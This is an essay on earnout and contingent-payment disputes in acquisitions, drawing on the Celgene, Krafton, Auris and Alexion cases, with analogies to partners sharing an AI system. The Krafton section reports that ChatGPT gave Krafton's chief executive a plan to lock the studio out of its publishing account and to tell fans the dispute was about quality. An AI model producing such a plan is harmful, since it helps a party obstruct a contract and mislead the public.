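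The maximum is also a poor benchmark for a sliding earnout, because its top payment may reward exceptional results that nobody thought likely. In the life sciences, most experimental drugs fail, and one failure can rule out a whole series of payments. If regulators had refused to approve Lemtrada, for example, Genzyme's shareholders would have lost the payments tied to its sales as well as the one due on approval.

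Buyers in general may not expect to pay so little. Two years after the sale, buyers in Quinn's data still expected to pay just under 55% of the nominal amount on average, well above SRS Acquiom's average of 35%. The comparison is rough because the samples come from different periods and kinds of company, but it suggests that low payments may have surprised buyers as well as sellers.

There are three obvious explanations for that kind of disappointment, and the payment figures are consistent with all of them. Suppose a hundred contracts have the same all-or-nothing payment and 21 of them pay. Each target may have had a 21% chance from the start, and the sellers may have been too optimistic. Or each may have had a 42% chance at signing, and then either buyers obstructed half of the businesses that would have succeeded or a recession halved the chance.

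Sellers objected in writing in 28 of SRS Acquiom's 100 deals and won a larger payment in about five of those (17%). A court or arbitrator issued a final judgment in only three deals. Since 41 deals paid nothing, at least 13 groups of sellers received nothing without objecting in writing. Some presumably accepted that they had missed the target, but others may have decided that a fight would cost too much. Sellers in deals with earnouts set aside an average of $332,000 for expenses after the sale, which would not pay for much of a lawsuit.

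Partners in an AI system would face the same difficulty if an agreed trigger never fired. The system might never have developed the relevant ability, or the partner running the tests might have avoided the ones that would have revealed it.

### The Celgene right

Bristol Myers Squibb bought Celgene, another drug company, for $74 billion in 2019. Late in the negotiations, it replaced some of the guaranteed money with a contingent value right (CVR), according to BioCentury's *Deal filing* (2019). For each share, Celgene's shareholders received $50 in cash, one Bristol Myers Squibb share and one CVR, which would pay either $9 or nothing.

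Under Bristol Myers Squibb's *Contingent Value Rights Agreement* (2019), the $9 depended on the FDA approving "all (but not less than all)" of three treatments. Ozanimod, for multiple sclerosis, and liso-cel, for a type of lymphoma, had to win approval by December 31, 2020, and ide-cel, for multiple myeloma, by March 31, 2021. Bristol Myers Squibb promised "Diligent Efforts", meaning roughly the effort a company would normally devote to a product with similar prospects. The definition let Bristol Myers Squibb consider a product's profitability but did not specify whether it could count the payment to the holders as a cost.

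The FDA approved ozanimod in time. It extended its review of liso-cel by three months, to November 16, 2020 (BioSpace, *With Celgene CVR Dead, Investors Miss Out on $6.4 Billion Payday*), and then missed that date. TipRanks' *Bristol Myers Says CVR Expires Due to Pending FDA Approval* attributes the second delay to pandemic travel restrictions, which had kept inspectors away from a contractor's plant in Texas.

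Bristol Myers Squibb's *Statement on Status of Liso-cel Application and Contingent Value Rights* (2021) reports that the contractor's plant was inspected from December 3 to 10 and that the response to the inspectors' observations took no more than eight days. The deadline passed without a decision, so the contract ended automatically and the rights stopped trading. Bristol Myers Squibb (2021) announced on February 5, 2021, five weeks after the deadline, that the FDA had approved liso-cel.

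The delay cost the holders about $6.4 billion. Those who had believed that the FDA would approve liso-cel were right but got nothing, because payment also depended on when the FDA approved it. An AI agreement that depended on a model reaching some ability by a fixed date would carry the same risk.

Different terms could have reduced the loss. If the contract had paid $3 for each approval, the delay to liso-cel would have cost holders $3 a right instead of $9. A clause that extended the deadline for delays outside the company's control might have preserved the whole payment, but the parties would then have had to agree on what caused the delay.

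They do not agree on that now. UMB Bank, which sued in June 2021 as trustee for the holders, alleges that Bristol Myers Squibb dragged out the process to avoid paying. According to the trade publication BioPharma Dive, UMB also claims in its complaint that the company left necessary information out of its initial application. BioPharma Dive also reported that the FDA had found problems at two manufacturing sites. Bristol Myers Squibb disputes the allegations. Over-optimism, obstruction and bad luck are all plausible explanations for the missed deadline, and more than one may have contributed.

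Much of the litigation has been about whether UMB was entitled to sue. After the 2024 dismissal over the flaw in its appointment, UMB appealed and filed a new suit. Judge Jesse Furman let the new suit go ahead in December 2025 but dismissed two of its five claims. As Jonathan Stempel of Reuters reported, the claim about Bristol Myers Squibb's efforts survived, and Furman left it to a jury to decide whether the company had acted in bad faith by removing the rights from the stock exchange.

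In August 2026, the Second Circuit appeals court revived the original suit as well. In *UMB Bank v. Bristol-Myers* (2026), the court emphasised that Bristol Myers Squibb had announced UMB's appointment to the holders and objected to it only after nearly two and a half years of litigation. Even if the appointment was faulty, the company had accepted it and could not use the fault to end the case.

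Other investors have had less success. Bloomberg Law's *Bristol-Myers Curbs Investor $6.4 Billion Payout Suit on Appeal* (2025) reports that the same appeals court rejected a fraud claim in May 2025 because the investors had not adequately alleged intent. A year later, Furman ruled that an individual holder had no right to enforce the contract, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bristol-Myers Shuts Down Lawsuit Over Celgene Investor Rights* (2026). None of the cases over the rights had a trial date when Bristol Myers Squibb filed its quarterly report at the end of July 2026. The August ruling sent UMB's first suit back to Furman's court, where the second was already under way. It did not decide whether the company had made diligent efforts.

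## How do buyers and sellers manipulate the result that triggers payment?

Lawsuits occasionally reveal the internal messages of the company in charge of a business, which makes it easier to see why the business missed its target. The fullest recent example concerns a video game.

### Krafton and Unknown Worlds

In October 2021 the South Korean games publisher Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the studio behind the underwater survival game *Subnautica*. It paid $500 million upfront and promised up to $250 million more, depending on the studio's revenue. Their dispute went to Delaware's Court of Chancery, where Will (2026) ruled in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc.* after a three-day trial. The 1,538 exhibits included messages between Krafton's executives.

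The earnout depended on the studio's revenue in its best four consecutive quarters up to the end of 2025, and the sellers could extend the period to June 2026. Krafton owed $3.12 for every dollar of revenue above $69.8 million, up to a cap of $250 million. The payment would reach that cap at about $149.9 million of revenue (69.8 + 250 ÷ 3.12). Between those two revenue figures, each extra dollar of sales added $3.12 to what Krafton owed, on top of the cost of making and selling the game.

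| Revenue in the best four quarters | Revenue above $69.8m | Earnout owed | Extra revenue minus earnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| $69.8m | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $100m | $30.2m | $94.2m | −$64.0m |
| $149.9m | $80.1m | $250m | −$169.9m |
| $200m | $130.2m | $250m | −$119.8m |
| $319.8m | $250m | $250m | $0 |

A buyer can sensibly pay more than a dollar for a dollar of revenue, because it expects a successful studio to keep earning for years. But the formula gave Krafton a strong reason to sell the next game late, because the same sales a year later would bring in the same money and add nothing to the earnout. If the contract had paid 62 cents per dollar over five years, steady sales would have earned the sellers about as much, and Krafton would have kept 38 cents of each extra dollar. But the sellers would have had to wait longer, and games often sell best soon after release.

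The sellers' main protection was that the studio's founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, and its president, Ted Gill, kept "operational control", including over launches, for as long as any one of them worked there. Krafton could dismiss them only for cause, which the contract defined narrowly.

### How Krafton stopped the release

By spring 2025 the studio planned to release *Subnautica 2* on August 14 in early access, selling an unfinished version and improving it with players' comments. Krafton's finance staff forecast that the release would trigger an earnout of $191.8 million, or $242.2 million in the best case. The lower figure implies revenue of about $131 million, well inside the range where extra sales cost Krafton money. Krafton's analysis valued the studio at only about $93.5 million.

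Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, had led the acquisition. He thought Krafton had overpaid and worried that paying the earnout would make him look like a pushover. At a meeting in May, he asked Cleveland whether there was any need to rush the release. A week later, some Krafton executives said the game was not ready because it lacked content and freshness. Others at Krafton disagreed. Its creative director thought it was better to go ahead with the release that year, and an employee assigned to the studio told a colleague he was beginning to suspect that people were looking for excuses not to pay.

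Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, warned Kim that he would probably still owe the earnout if he fired the three managers, even for cause, and that firing them could lead to a lawsuit. Kim then consulted ChatGPT and got a similar answer, that the earnout would be difficult to cancel. At the chatbot's suggestion, he set up a task force, "Project X", to negotiate a deal on the earnout or take over the studio.

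Kim also asked ChatGPT what to do if there was no deal. The resulting plan recommended locking down the studio's publishing rights and its access to the code, telling fans that the dispute was about quality, and preparing a legal defence. Will found that Krafton followed most of these recommendations over the next month. Kim already had the motive, and both Park and the chatbot had given him reason to stop. What ChatGPT added was a detailed plan for going ahead. (Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted some of the relevant chats.)

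Krafton's most effective step was to lock the managers out of their publishing account on Steam, the largest online shop for the studio's PC games. The contract gave the managers the right to decide when to launch, but without the account they had no practical way to release *Subnautica 2*. The lockout pushed Gill into talks about settling the earnout for a lower amount. When the talks stalled, Krafton dismissed all three managers on July 1, put its own people on the studio's board, and had the new board resolve that the game could not come out without its approval.

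A control right over an AI system could fail in the same way. One partner might have the contractual right to decide when to release a model, while another runs the servers and holds the passwords.

### The ruling and the settlement

Krafton gave one reason in its dismissal letters, that the managers intended to release the game prematurely. During the lawsuit, Krafton dropped that reason and argued instead that the founders had secretly gone into semi-retirement and that all three managers had copied large amounts of company data.

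Will rejected both. Cleveland was working only about four hours a week, mostly on a film adaptation, and McGuire had moved to research on the social effects of games. But Krafton's executives had known about the new roles, and the founders had openly cut their salaries from nearly $400,000 to $100,000. The copying was wrong, and the two founders alone had taken about 172,000 files. But the managers had done it to protect the studio's work during a takeover, and they kept the files confidential and returned them.

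In March 2026 the court ordered Krafton to reinstate Gill as the studio's chief executive and restore his access to Steam. It did not reinstate the founders, because one manager was enough to preserve the sellers' control. It also extended the earnout period by 258 days, the time between Gill's dismissal and the ruling. This moved the deadline to September 15, 2026, and the sellers could extend it to March 15, 2027. The court was to decide in a second phase whether Krafton had wrongfully reduced the earnout itself and how much it might owe in damages.

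*크래프톤, '서브노티카' 언노운월즈 전 경영진과 합의* (문, 2026) reports that *Subnautica 2* went on sale on May 15, 2026, and sold four million copies in five days. A year earlier, Krafton had forecast sales of about 1.67 million copies by the end of 2025. *Krafton agrees to pay Subnautica 2 bonuses after CEO who used ChatGPT* (The Next Web, 2026) puts first-week revenue at an estimated $100 million. If all of that revenue counted under the contract, it would have been enough for an earnout of about $94 million.

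The extension did not replace everything the sellers had lost, because the contract counted only complete calendar quarters. An August 2025 release could have contributed ten and a half months of sales by the end of June 2026, the last date under the original terms. The May 2026 release could contribute only seven and a half months by the end of December, the end of the last complete quarter before the new final deadline.

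Krafton's internal messages are much better evidence of why it acted than the game's later sales. The Next Web argues that the game's success effectively proved that Krafton had tried to sabotage a hit, but the studio had nine more months to work on the game, and the version planned for August 2025 might have sold badly.

The two sides settled on July 1, 2026, before the second phase. *Messy Subnautica 2 saga ends with Unknown Worlds CEO departing again* (Holt, 2026) reports that Gill, the studio's chief executive, left by mutual agreement. Gill said that everyone at the studio would receive a bonus in three annual instalments, including recent hires whom the original terms left out, and that the developers of *Subnautica 2* would get significantly more than the original agreement provided. 문 reports that Krafton announced the end of the lawsuit without disclosing the terms, so outsiders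 cannot tell how much of the $250 million the former shareholders recovered.

### Evidence from many acquisitions

Krafton might be an extreme case. To find out whether buyers generally hold results down, researchers look for unusual patterns in buyers' accounts, since most earnouts depend on them. Viarengo (2015) reports in *Essays on earnout agreements in M&As* that, of the 498 earnouts that Cain and colleagues studied, 86% used accounting measures and 12.2% used non-financial milestones.

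A buyer can lower a business's reported profit by changing the accounting or by changing what the business does. Suppose the business is heading for a profit of $10.2 million, and the sellers will receive $5 million if profit reaches $10 million. In December the buyer could add $300,000 to its estimate of the bills customers won't pay. An auditor may ask for the reasons. The buyer could instead run a $300,000 advertising campaign in December that it had planned for January. Either way, profit falls to $9.9 million and the buyer saves $5 million. But the campaign really took place, the accounts record it correctly, and the business may benefit from it.

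Accountants call the second method real activities manipulation. Roychowdhury's *Earnings management through real activities manipulation* defines it as departing from normal business practice mainly to meet an earnings threshold. Researchers cannot observe a manager's purpose, so they estimate what would be normal for a similar company and compare the company's actual figures with that estimate. Roychowdhury does this for cash flow, production costs and spending that managers can easily adjust, such as advertising. To detect manipulation on paper, a standard method is to predict the gap between a company's profit and its cash flow from its sales growth and its plant and equipment. A gap much larger than predicted suggests that managers have been adjusting their accounting estimates.

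Coelho and Loureiro (2023), in *Do Earnouts Create the Right Incentives?*, applied this approach to buyers that had promised earnouts in acquisitions completed between 1998 and 2017. They found that buyers pushed their earnings down while the earnout was running, more through real business decisions than through accounting estimates. Buyers that manipulated earnings more tended to pay less in earnouts. The deals were American, according to *The role of earnouts in mergers and acquisitions* (Coelho, 2025), a thesis that includes the study.

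The later journal version, *Do earnouts create the right incentives?* (2025), goes further and concludes that the manipulation reduces what buyers pay. It also finds that buyers are most likely to manipulate the result through real business decisions in deals paid mainly in cash. One possible reason is that sellers paid in cash have less to do with the buyer afterward than sellers who receive its shares and can keep watching it as shareholders.

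These results fit what Krafton did, but they are indirect evidence. A buyer that is combining two businesses may spend heavily on advertising, staff or new systems for good reasons, and the statistical method can misclassify that spending as manipulation. A bad year would also lower both the buyer's earnings and the earnout. These explanations account less well for the pattern being strongest in cash deals, though buyers that pay cash may differ from other buyers in ways that also affect their spending. Even if the average effect is real, we can't tell from it how much of the gap between promised and actual payments comes from manipulation.

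Buyers also have a reason to push their earnings up, because shareholders like higher profits. In *Fair Value of Earnouts*, Ferguson, Hu and Lam (2024) found that many Australian buyers used the earnout itself to do this. A buyer that expects to pay $6 million can first record an estimated debt of $10 million, later reduce it to $6 million, and report the $4 million difference as a gain. The seller receives the same amount either way, but the buyer reports higher profits after the acquisition.

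This finding weakens Quinn's case for shared uncertainty, which relied on the fall in American buyers' estimates after the sale. If some American buyers also started with inflated estimates, the average estimate could have fallen regardless of what the sellers knew. It would also be less clear that low payments surprise buyers.

### When the sellers are in charge

Sellers who still run the business are tempted to inflate the result. At Unknown Worlds, they could have gained $3.12 by spending $2 of the studio's money on advertising that brought in only $1 of sales. They also had a reason to release a game before the deadline whether or not it was ready. Krafton's original complaint therefore described a real danger, even though the court found that Krafton was looking for a pretext. The contract limited the danger by requiring the managers to act in good faith and run the studio as they had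 before. That past practice included early access, as the studio had put the first *Subnautica* on sale in 2014, four years before the full version.

Roychowdhury found signs of similar behaviour among companies trying to avoid reporting a loss. They offered discounts to increase sales, cut spending they could postpone, and made more goods than they needed. Overproduction raises profit because accountants spread a factory's fixed costs over everything it makes. Suppose a factory has fixed costs of $1 million and sells 10,000 machines. If it makes 10,000, each carries $100 of the fixed costs, and all $1 million counts against this year's profit. If it makes 20,000, each carries $50, so only $500,000 counts this year. The other $500,000 is recorded as part of the value of the unsold machines. Profit rises by $500,000 without any extra sales, and the buyer is left with 10,000 machines that may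 be hard to sell.

A seller may also be able to delay income until after the sale. *When No One's Looking, Merging Firms Manipulate Earnings*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes research on the period between a merger's announcement and its completion. Earnings per share at the companies being acquired fell by 58% from the quarters before the announcement, and for every dollar by which these companies held down their earnings, 21 cents went to boost the buyer's. The research did not concern earnouts, and uncertainty about a merger can damage a business without any manipulation. But a seller with an earnout would have a motive to hold down earnings before closing, because any order it delayed until afterwards would count towards the earnout target.

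The pressure on sellers is particularly strong in the many Chinese acquisitions that use a performance commitment. The buyer pays the full price early, and the seller promises a certain profit for each of the next few years, often three. If the business earns less, the seller must hand back part of the price in cash or shares. A common formula divides the shortfall by the total promised profit and multiplies by the price. If the price is 1.2 billion yuan and the seller has promised 300 million yuan of profit over three years, each yuan of missing profit costs the seller four yuan. A seller who promised 100 million yuan this year and is heading for 97 million would owe 12 million, and could avoid this by shipping orders early or postponing repairs.

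Such a seller may gain little by going far above the promised profit and would do better to save any surplus for the following year. If many sellers did this, profits would cluster just above the promised figures. Honest managers might produce the same cluster by working hard until they reached the target and then relaxing, so it would not prove manipulation. A sharp fall in profit once the commitment ended would be more suspicious, particularly if the same managers were still in charge.

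### Choosing what counts

A milestone payment avoids most accounting disputes, but if it depends on a clinical trial, the company conducting the trial can still choose what kind to run.

In December 2018 the Japanese drug company Astellas bought Potenza Therapeutics, which was developing cancer treatments, for $164.4 million. It promised to pay another $80 million once it started the first Phase II trial of one drug, and $35 million once it started the first for another. Phase I trials mainly test whether a drug is safe, and Phase II trials begin to test whether it works. According to Pierson Ferdinand's *Court Of Chancery Rules Astellas Not Obligated To Pay $115 Million* (2026), the contract defined a Phase II trial as one that tested safety and preliminary effectiveness in patients with "the disease or condition" under study.

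Astellas ran trials it called Phase 1b and later added more groups of patients. The sellers argued that these additions had turned the studies into Phase II trials, partly because some of them used a statistical design with "Phase 2" in its name. In March 2026 the court ruled that Astellas had never started a Phase II trial as the contract defined it, because the contract referred to a single disease and each of these trials included patients with several kinds of cancer. Astellas therefore did not owe the $115 million in milestone payments.

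The sellers also claim that Astellas acted in bad faith. The court found it plausible that Astellas had designed the clinical trials to avoid paying for drugs that would not advance to Phase III, the large trials that usually come before approval. It let the claim go to trial, where the sellers will first have to show that they did not sue too late. The claim is unproven, and Astellas may have had ordinary scientific reasons for its design, since early cancer trials often include several types of tumour. But if the sellers are right, Astellas could avoid the payment while truthfully reporting that no Phase II trial had begun.

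### Why falsified numbers are rare in these disputes

The side that controls the business and gains from a particular result will usually change the timing, the effort or the definition before it falsifies a number. Falsifying accounts is fraud and leaves a record that someone can later prove wrong, whereas delaying a product or redesigning a trial is a normal business decision. There is nearly always a respectable reason for it, which the people deciding may even believe. Neither the Krafton dispute nor the Astellas one was about a false figure. An auditor who checked Unknown Worlds' revenue for late 2025 could have found every sale correctly recorded, because the missing sales were of a game that Krafton had kept off the market.

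Some falsification must escape notice, so these cases probably make it look rarer than it is. They also make motives look easier to prove than they are. The case against Krafton was strong because its executives wrote so much down, and a more discreet buyer might have obtained the same delay by saying that the game needed more work. Access to the accounts would not have helped the sellers much against such a delay. Similarly, partners who share an AI system could receive accurate test results and still be misled if one of them chose when to run the tests and how much effort to put into them.

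### Sellers who expect trouble

Sellers can protect themselves by refusing earnouts from buyers they do not trust. Viarengo examined 5,584 American acquisitions between 2005 and 2013 and measured how much each buyer appeared to have managed its earnings before the deal. Those that appeared to have done so less were more likely to use earnouts, even among otherwise similar buyers. Sellers' caution is the natural explanation, but buyers' preferences may also contribute. A company that has inflated its earnings to raise its share price, for example, may prefer to pay with its overvalued shares.

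The thesis also considers what sellers can expect from a lawsuit. Suppose a buyer withholds a $10 million earnout, the sellers have a 40% chance of winning the full amount in court, and each side would spend $2 million on lawyers. On average, the sellers would gain $2 million from going to court (40% of $10 million, minus legal fees), and the buyer would lose $6 million (the same $4 million, plus its own fees). They should therefore settle for between $2 million and $6 million, which saves the buyer at least $4 million for refusing to pay what it owes. Sellers who foresee this will value a promise of $10 million at much less, or ask for cash instead.

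If that is right, earnouts should be more common where courts work well. Viarengo tested this on 22,693 acquisitions in several countries between 2000 and 2012, using measures of enforcement such as the strength of investor protection and the average length of a contract trial. Earnouts were more common in countries with better enforcement, and they made up a larger share of the price. But good courts can't be the whole explanation, because in the sample that Dahlen cites, earnouts were almost four times as common in Britain as in Germany, where courts also enforce contracts reliably.

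Sellers may turn down earnouts from the buyers they trust least. If so, the buyers that Coelho and Loureiro studied were more trustworthy than average, and manipulation would probably be worse if sellers accepted earnouts from everyone. Organisations that already share control of an AI system may not be able to choose their partners so carefully.

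## What do courts do when the parties fall out?

Many of the largest earnout disputes end up in Delaware, where a large share of American companies are incorporated. A judge there must decide from documents and testimony what the buyer promised, whether it kept the promise, and what the sellers' lost chance of payment was worth. The judge has to do this without knowing for certain whether a regulator would have approved a product if the buyer had tried harder. The dispute over Johnson & Johnson's purchase of Auris Health raised all three questions.

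### The sale of Auris

Johnson & Johnson (J&J), which sells surgical instruments, regarded Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci robot as an "existential threat" because hospitals that used the robot also bought Intuitive's instruments. J&J was developing its own robot, Verb, with a subsidiary of Alphabet, but the project had fallen behind by late 2018. Auris had two machines that were more promising than Verb. Monarch steered a thin scope through the airways to diagnose lung cancer, and iPlatform was a six-armed robot for general surgery. Auris's managers hesitated to sell the company to J&J, partly because they feared that J&J would treat iPlatform as a rival to Verb.

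LeGrow (2026), in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*, sets out the terms for the Delaware Supreme Court. In February 2019 J&J agreed to pay $3.4 billion at closing and up to $2.35 billion more for ten milestones, each of them all-or-nothing:

| Milestone | Payment | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| iPlatform cleared for one upper and one lower abdominal operation | $400m | End of 2021 |
| iPlatform cleared for four broader groups of operations | $150m each | End of 2023 |
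| Monarch cleared for urological procedures | $100m | End of 2020 |
| Monarch cleared for destroying diseased soft tissue | $100m | End of 2022 |
| Either robot cleared for a procedure in the digestive tract | $150m | End of 2023 |
| Robot sales of $575m in total | $500m | End of 2022 |
| Robot sales of $1.65bn in total | $500m | End of 2024 |

All eight regulatory milestones required "510(k) premarket notification". This is the FDA's quickest route for a new device, and it is open to devices similar enough to one already on the market.

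J&J promised "commercially reasonable efforts" to achieve the regulatory milestones. The contract defined these as J&J's usual practice for "priority medical device products" with similar potential at a similar stage. J&J could consider ten factors, including safety, the difficulty of getting approval and the expected profit. It could not act with the intention of avoiding an earnout payment, or let the cost of a payment influence its decisions.

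### What Johnson & Johnson did to the robot

Within days of closing, J&J started Project Manhattan, a contest between iPlatform and Verb. Over 25 days, eight surgeons tried seven operations on both machines. The operations were much harder than the ones Auris had chosen for its first milestone. More than 80 Auris employees dropped their planned work to get an early prototype ready. iPlatform won, but the hasty repairs set its development back.

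J&J then decided to merge the two robots, although its own forecast showed that this would add a year. When J&J's chief executive, Alex Gorsky, asked why the merged robot was worth less than the two separate ones, the chief financial officer replied that the figures still assumed full payment of the Auris milestones, and that the merger looked better after considering what would happen to the contingent payment. Gorsky approved the merger, and more than 200 Verb employees moved to the iPlatform team. Within a year, every engineer in iPlatform's original clinical engineering group had left.

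Auris had planned to seek clearance first for simple operations, such as gallbladder removal, and later for harder ones. J&J wanted to start with a gastric bypass, which would make the robot more competitive but harder to get approved. In April 2020 J&J wrote the value of the milestones down to zero, which gave it an accounting gain of about $984 million, and it soon stopped offering Auris's staff bonuses for meeting them. It gave up on iPlatform at the end of 2021 without submitting it for approval, and never paid any of the $2.35 billion.

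Much of this would have been ordinary management if J&J had bought Auris for a fixed price. A company with two unfinished robots has good reason to compare them and keep the best parts of each. Fortis Advisors, representing Auris's former shareholders, sued because J&J had promised to put the milestones first.

### Why the efforts clause held

J&J argued that the ten factors entitled it to weigh profit and competition against the milestones. The Supreme Court disagreed because of the order of the clause. The clause first required J&J to make efforts "to achieve" each milestone, then set the level of effort by comparison with J&J's priority devices, and only then listed the factors. LeGrow reasoned that J&J's reading would have let the factors cancel the promise they were supposed to refine.

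The comparison with Velys, an orthopaedic robot and J&J's only comparable priority device, hurt J&J's case. J&J had not made Velys compete for survival, merged it with another robot or abandoned the plan to start with a simple version. It had also given the Velys teams tight timetables and cash bonuses for quick approval.

The ten factors did protect J&J over Monarch. After a setback in a clinical study, J&J spent a long time trying to persuade the FDA that it did not need another study. It failed and missed the deadline, but the trial court held that these efforts were reasonable. J&J could choose a bad route to a milestone as long as it did not put other goals ahead of reaching that milestone.

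The efforts clause did not cover the two sales milestones, which made up $1 billion of the possible $2.35 billion. The trial court found that J&J had broken its separate promise not to avoid payment, but Fortis could not prove that the breach had caused the missed sales, so the former shareholders recovered nothing for those milestones.

### When the named approval route closed

In August 2019 the FDA told the companies that new surgical robots like iPlatform no longer qualified for 510(k) clearance. In January 2020 it confirmed that iPlatform could use the De Novo route, which is meant for novel devices and usually takes longer. J&J's analysts expected a delay of only about 60 days, and Auris had left a five-month margin in the schedule. But the first milestone required 510(k) clearance, not De Novo approval.

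Vice Chancellor Lori Will, who later decided the Krafton case, ruled at trial that J&J should have pursued De Novo approval and treated it as equivalent. She relied on the implied covenant, the duty of good faith that courts read into a contract to cover events the parties could not have foreseen. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed this part of her decision in January 2026.

The court found no gap in the contract to fill. Every regulatory milestone specified 510(k) clearance, and one of the ten factors was "guidance or developments from the FDA". The De Novo route already existed when the companies signed, and the FDA had warned Auris four months before they signed that 510(k) clearance might not be available for iPlatform. Fortis replied that both companies had considered 510(k) the only logical route. LeGrow answered that this showed the change was unlikely, but that the companies could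 still have foreseen it and bargained over it.

The court had been just as strict in an earlier case about mobile phones. A company had promised not to compete with its partners in "Cellular Service", and regulators later created a new kind of wireless licence. The court refused to extend the promise to the new licence, even though nobody could have named it in the original contract.

Courts also apply the covenant against a party that abuses discretion the contract gives it. In another old case, an underwriter could cancel a sale if "in its absolute judgment" market conditions made the sale inadvisable. The court held that the underwriter still had to exercise that judgment honestly. Judges are thus more willing to review how a party uses its discretion than to change which event triggers payment.

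J&J still had to pursue the later iPlatform milestones. Once the FDA had approved the robot for a first operation through De Novo, J&J could have used that version as the existing device for comparison, which would have reopened the 510(k) route. J&J therefore had to seek De Novo approval as a step towards those milestones, although the approval itself would have earned the sellers nothing.

A few extra words would have protected the first milestone. In *Delaware Supreme Court's Earnout Decision Reinforces Primacy of Contract*, Holmes, Halper and colleagues advise companies to define milestones so that they include alternative or successor routes. Partners in an AI system would need similar wording if their trigger named a particular test. Tests of AI systems go out of date quickly, so a partner would struggle to convince a judge that nobody could have foreseen the test being replaced.

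The ruling is harsh on the sellers, given the finding that the change made little difference to iPlatform. But the two routes are not generally interchangeable. J&J told the court that De Novo applications succeed about half the time at best, compared with about 85% for 510(k). A buyer might have offered less for the harder approval, so a judge who substitutes one for the other has to guess what the buyer would have paid.

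### A patient's death and a near-certain milestone

The fraud claim concerned the $100 million that J&J would owe if Monarch won clearance for destroying soft tissue. On a call in January 2019, Gorsky told Auris's founder, Frederic Moll, this milestone was so certain that J&J saw the money as effectively an upfront payment. The milestone depended on a J&J catheter that the FDA had not yet approved for use in the lungs. A patient in J&J's lung study had died the previous month, and the FDA had opened an investigation that threatened a long delay. J&J's deal team had learned of this ten days before the call, but J&J did not tell Auris until after the sale.

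J&J argued that Gorsky had sincerely believed what he said, since its internal analyses still gave the milestone an 85% chance. The court replied that a speaker who is recklessly indifferent to the truth can commit fraud without knowing that a statement is false. Gorsky's assurance had also given Auris no reason to ask further questions.

J&J tried to block this claim by citing a clause in the contract that limited most later claims to a fixed procedure. But under Delaware law, a company keeps the right to sue over a lie told outside the contract unless it has clearly promised not to rely on such statements. Auris had not made that promise to J&J, though J&J had made it to Auris.

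The buyer, J&J, had the private information here because the milestone depended on its own product, whereas in most discussions of earnouts the seller has it. J&J's offer of a contingent payment therefore misled Auris about J&J's confidence. Partners in an AI system could be misled in the same way if one of them proposed a trigger after seeing test results that it had not shared.

### The size of the award

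Will valued each missed iPlatform milestone by multiplying its payment by the chance of success that the two companies had estimated at the time of the sale. She gave the first, worth $400 million, a 75% chance, and the other five, worth $150 million each, an 80% chance. Fortis therefore won $300 million for the first and $600 million for the other five, one of which Monarch could also have met. With about $61 million for the fraud and some interest, the award came to over $1 billion.

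Quinn Emanuel's *Mergers & Acquisitions Update* (2026) treats the Supreme Court's removal of the $300 million as the main news. Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented Fortis, emphasises the final judgment of about $811 million, which the Delaware court entered on January 26, 2026. The firm calls it the largest earnout award in the state's history. About $661 million of the judgment is damages, and the remaining $150 million is presumably interest.

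Even so, the damages come to only 28% of the maximum earnout. The sellers waited more than five years after suing in October 2020, and almost seven after signing the contract. The two sides produced over 1.5 million documents and questioned witnesses for 78 days before a ten-day trial. In the Krafton case, by contrast, the court restored a manager's control within nine months of his dismissal, while there was still a game to release. J&J had abandoned iPlatform long before Fortis won, so the court could only award money.

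### Whose efforts set the standard?

The Auris contract used an inward-looking standard, which compares a buyer's efforts with its own usual practice. An outward-looking standard compares them with what similar companies would do.

The drug company Alexion accepted an outward-looking standard when it bought Syntimmune in 2018. It paid $400 million and promised $800 million more for eight milestones in developing an antibody for rare autoimmune diseases. According to Zurn (2024), in *Shareholder Representative Services LLC v. Alexion Pharmaceuticals, Inc.*, most of the drug supply turned out to be contaminated, the pandemic halted the trials, and Alexion moved money to other projects. But it kept going, and in 2021 started a new trial in healthy volunteers and chose two new diseases to pursue.

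AstraZeneca then promised its shareholders $500 million in recurring savings and other gains from buying Alexion, and completed the purchase in July 2021. Within three weeks Alexion paused a study that was due to treat its first patient the following week. In September it received early results from the volunteers. The results resembled earlier ones, but Alexion's staff began describing them as new and worrying. Outside experts saw no safety problem, and a consultant thought the evidence justified resuming the trial, but Alexion ended the programme in December.

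Zurn found that the pursuit of AstraZeneca's savings had influenced or driven the decision, and that Alexion had broken its promise. The outward-looking standard helped the sellers, because a similar company that did not have to keep AstraZeneca's promise would have judged the drug on its safety, effectiveness and prospects. Under an inward-looking standard, Alexion could have argued that it often moved money between projects, as it had in 2020, and that it had treated this drug the same way as its others.

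J&J might have done better under the standard in Alexion's contract, because it could have called experts to testify that large device makers routinely compare and merge overlapping products after an acquisition. Under J&J's actual contract, Fortis only had to show that J&J had treated Velys better, and most of the evidence was in J&J's files.

Judging a buyer's efforts against its own work on other projects gives sellers little protection if the buyer neglects all its projects, while judging them against what similar companies would do works poorly if few companies are comparable. At least four competitors were developing drugs like Alexion's. Only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI systems, and they keep many of their methods secret, so a judge would have trouble working out what a similar developer would have done.

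### Putting a price on a lost chance

Alexion's first milestone was a successful Phase I trial. Zurn found that the drug had already met the milestone's conditions, so Alexion owed the full $130 million. The other seven milestones were harder to value because nobody knew whether the drug would have reached them.

In a second ruling, Zurn (2025) multiplied each payment by the chance that it would be earned, as that chance stood just before Alexion ended the programme. The second milestone, for example, would have paid $120 million when the first patient received the drug in a late-stage trial for any disease. Alexion was developing the drug for two diseases and had estimated a 43% chance of reaching that stage with one and a 50% chance with the other. If the two are independent, the chance of reaching it with at least one is 0.43 + 0.50 − (0.43 × 0.50), or 71.5%. The subtraction avoids double-counting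 the cases where both succeed.

The expected payment was therefore 0.715 × $120 million, or $85.8 million. Alexion would not have paid it until July 2025, about three and a half years after it ended the programme. Zurn discounted the sum at 3.58% a year, which reduced it to $75.5 million. The same method gave these figures for all seven milestones:

| Milestone | Full payment | Chance | Expected payment | Value in December 2021 |
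|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late-stage trial, first disease | $120m | 71.5% | $85.8m | $75.5m |
| Late-stage trial, second disease | $120m | 21.5% | $25.8m | $22.6m |
| US approval, first disease | $150m | 53.8% | $80.7m | $64.1m |
| US approval, second disease | $150m | 10.2% | $15.3m | $11.7m |
| European approval, first disease | $25m | 29.5% | $7.4m | $5.5m |
| European approval, second disease | $25m | 2.6% | $0.6m | $0.5m |
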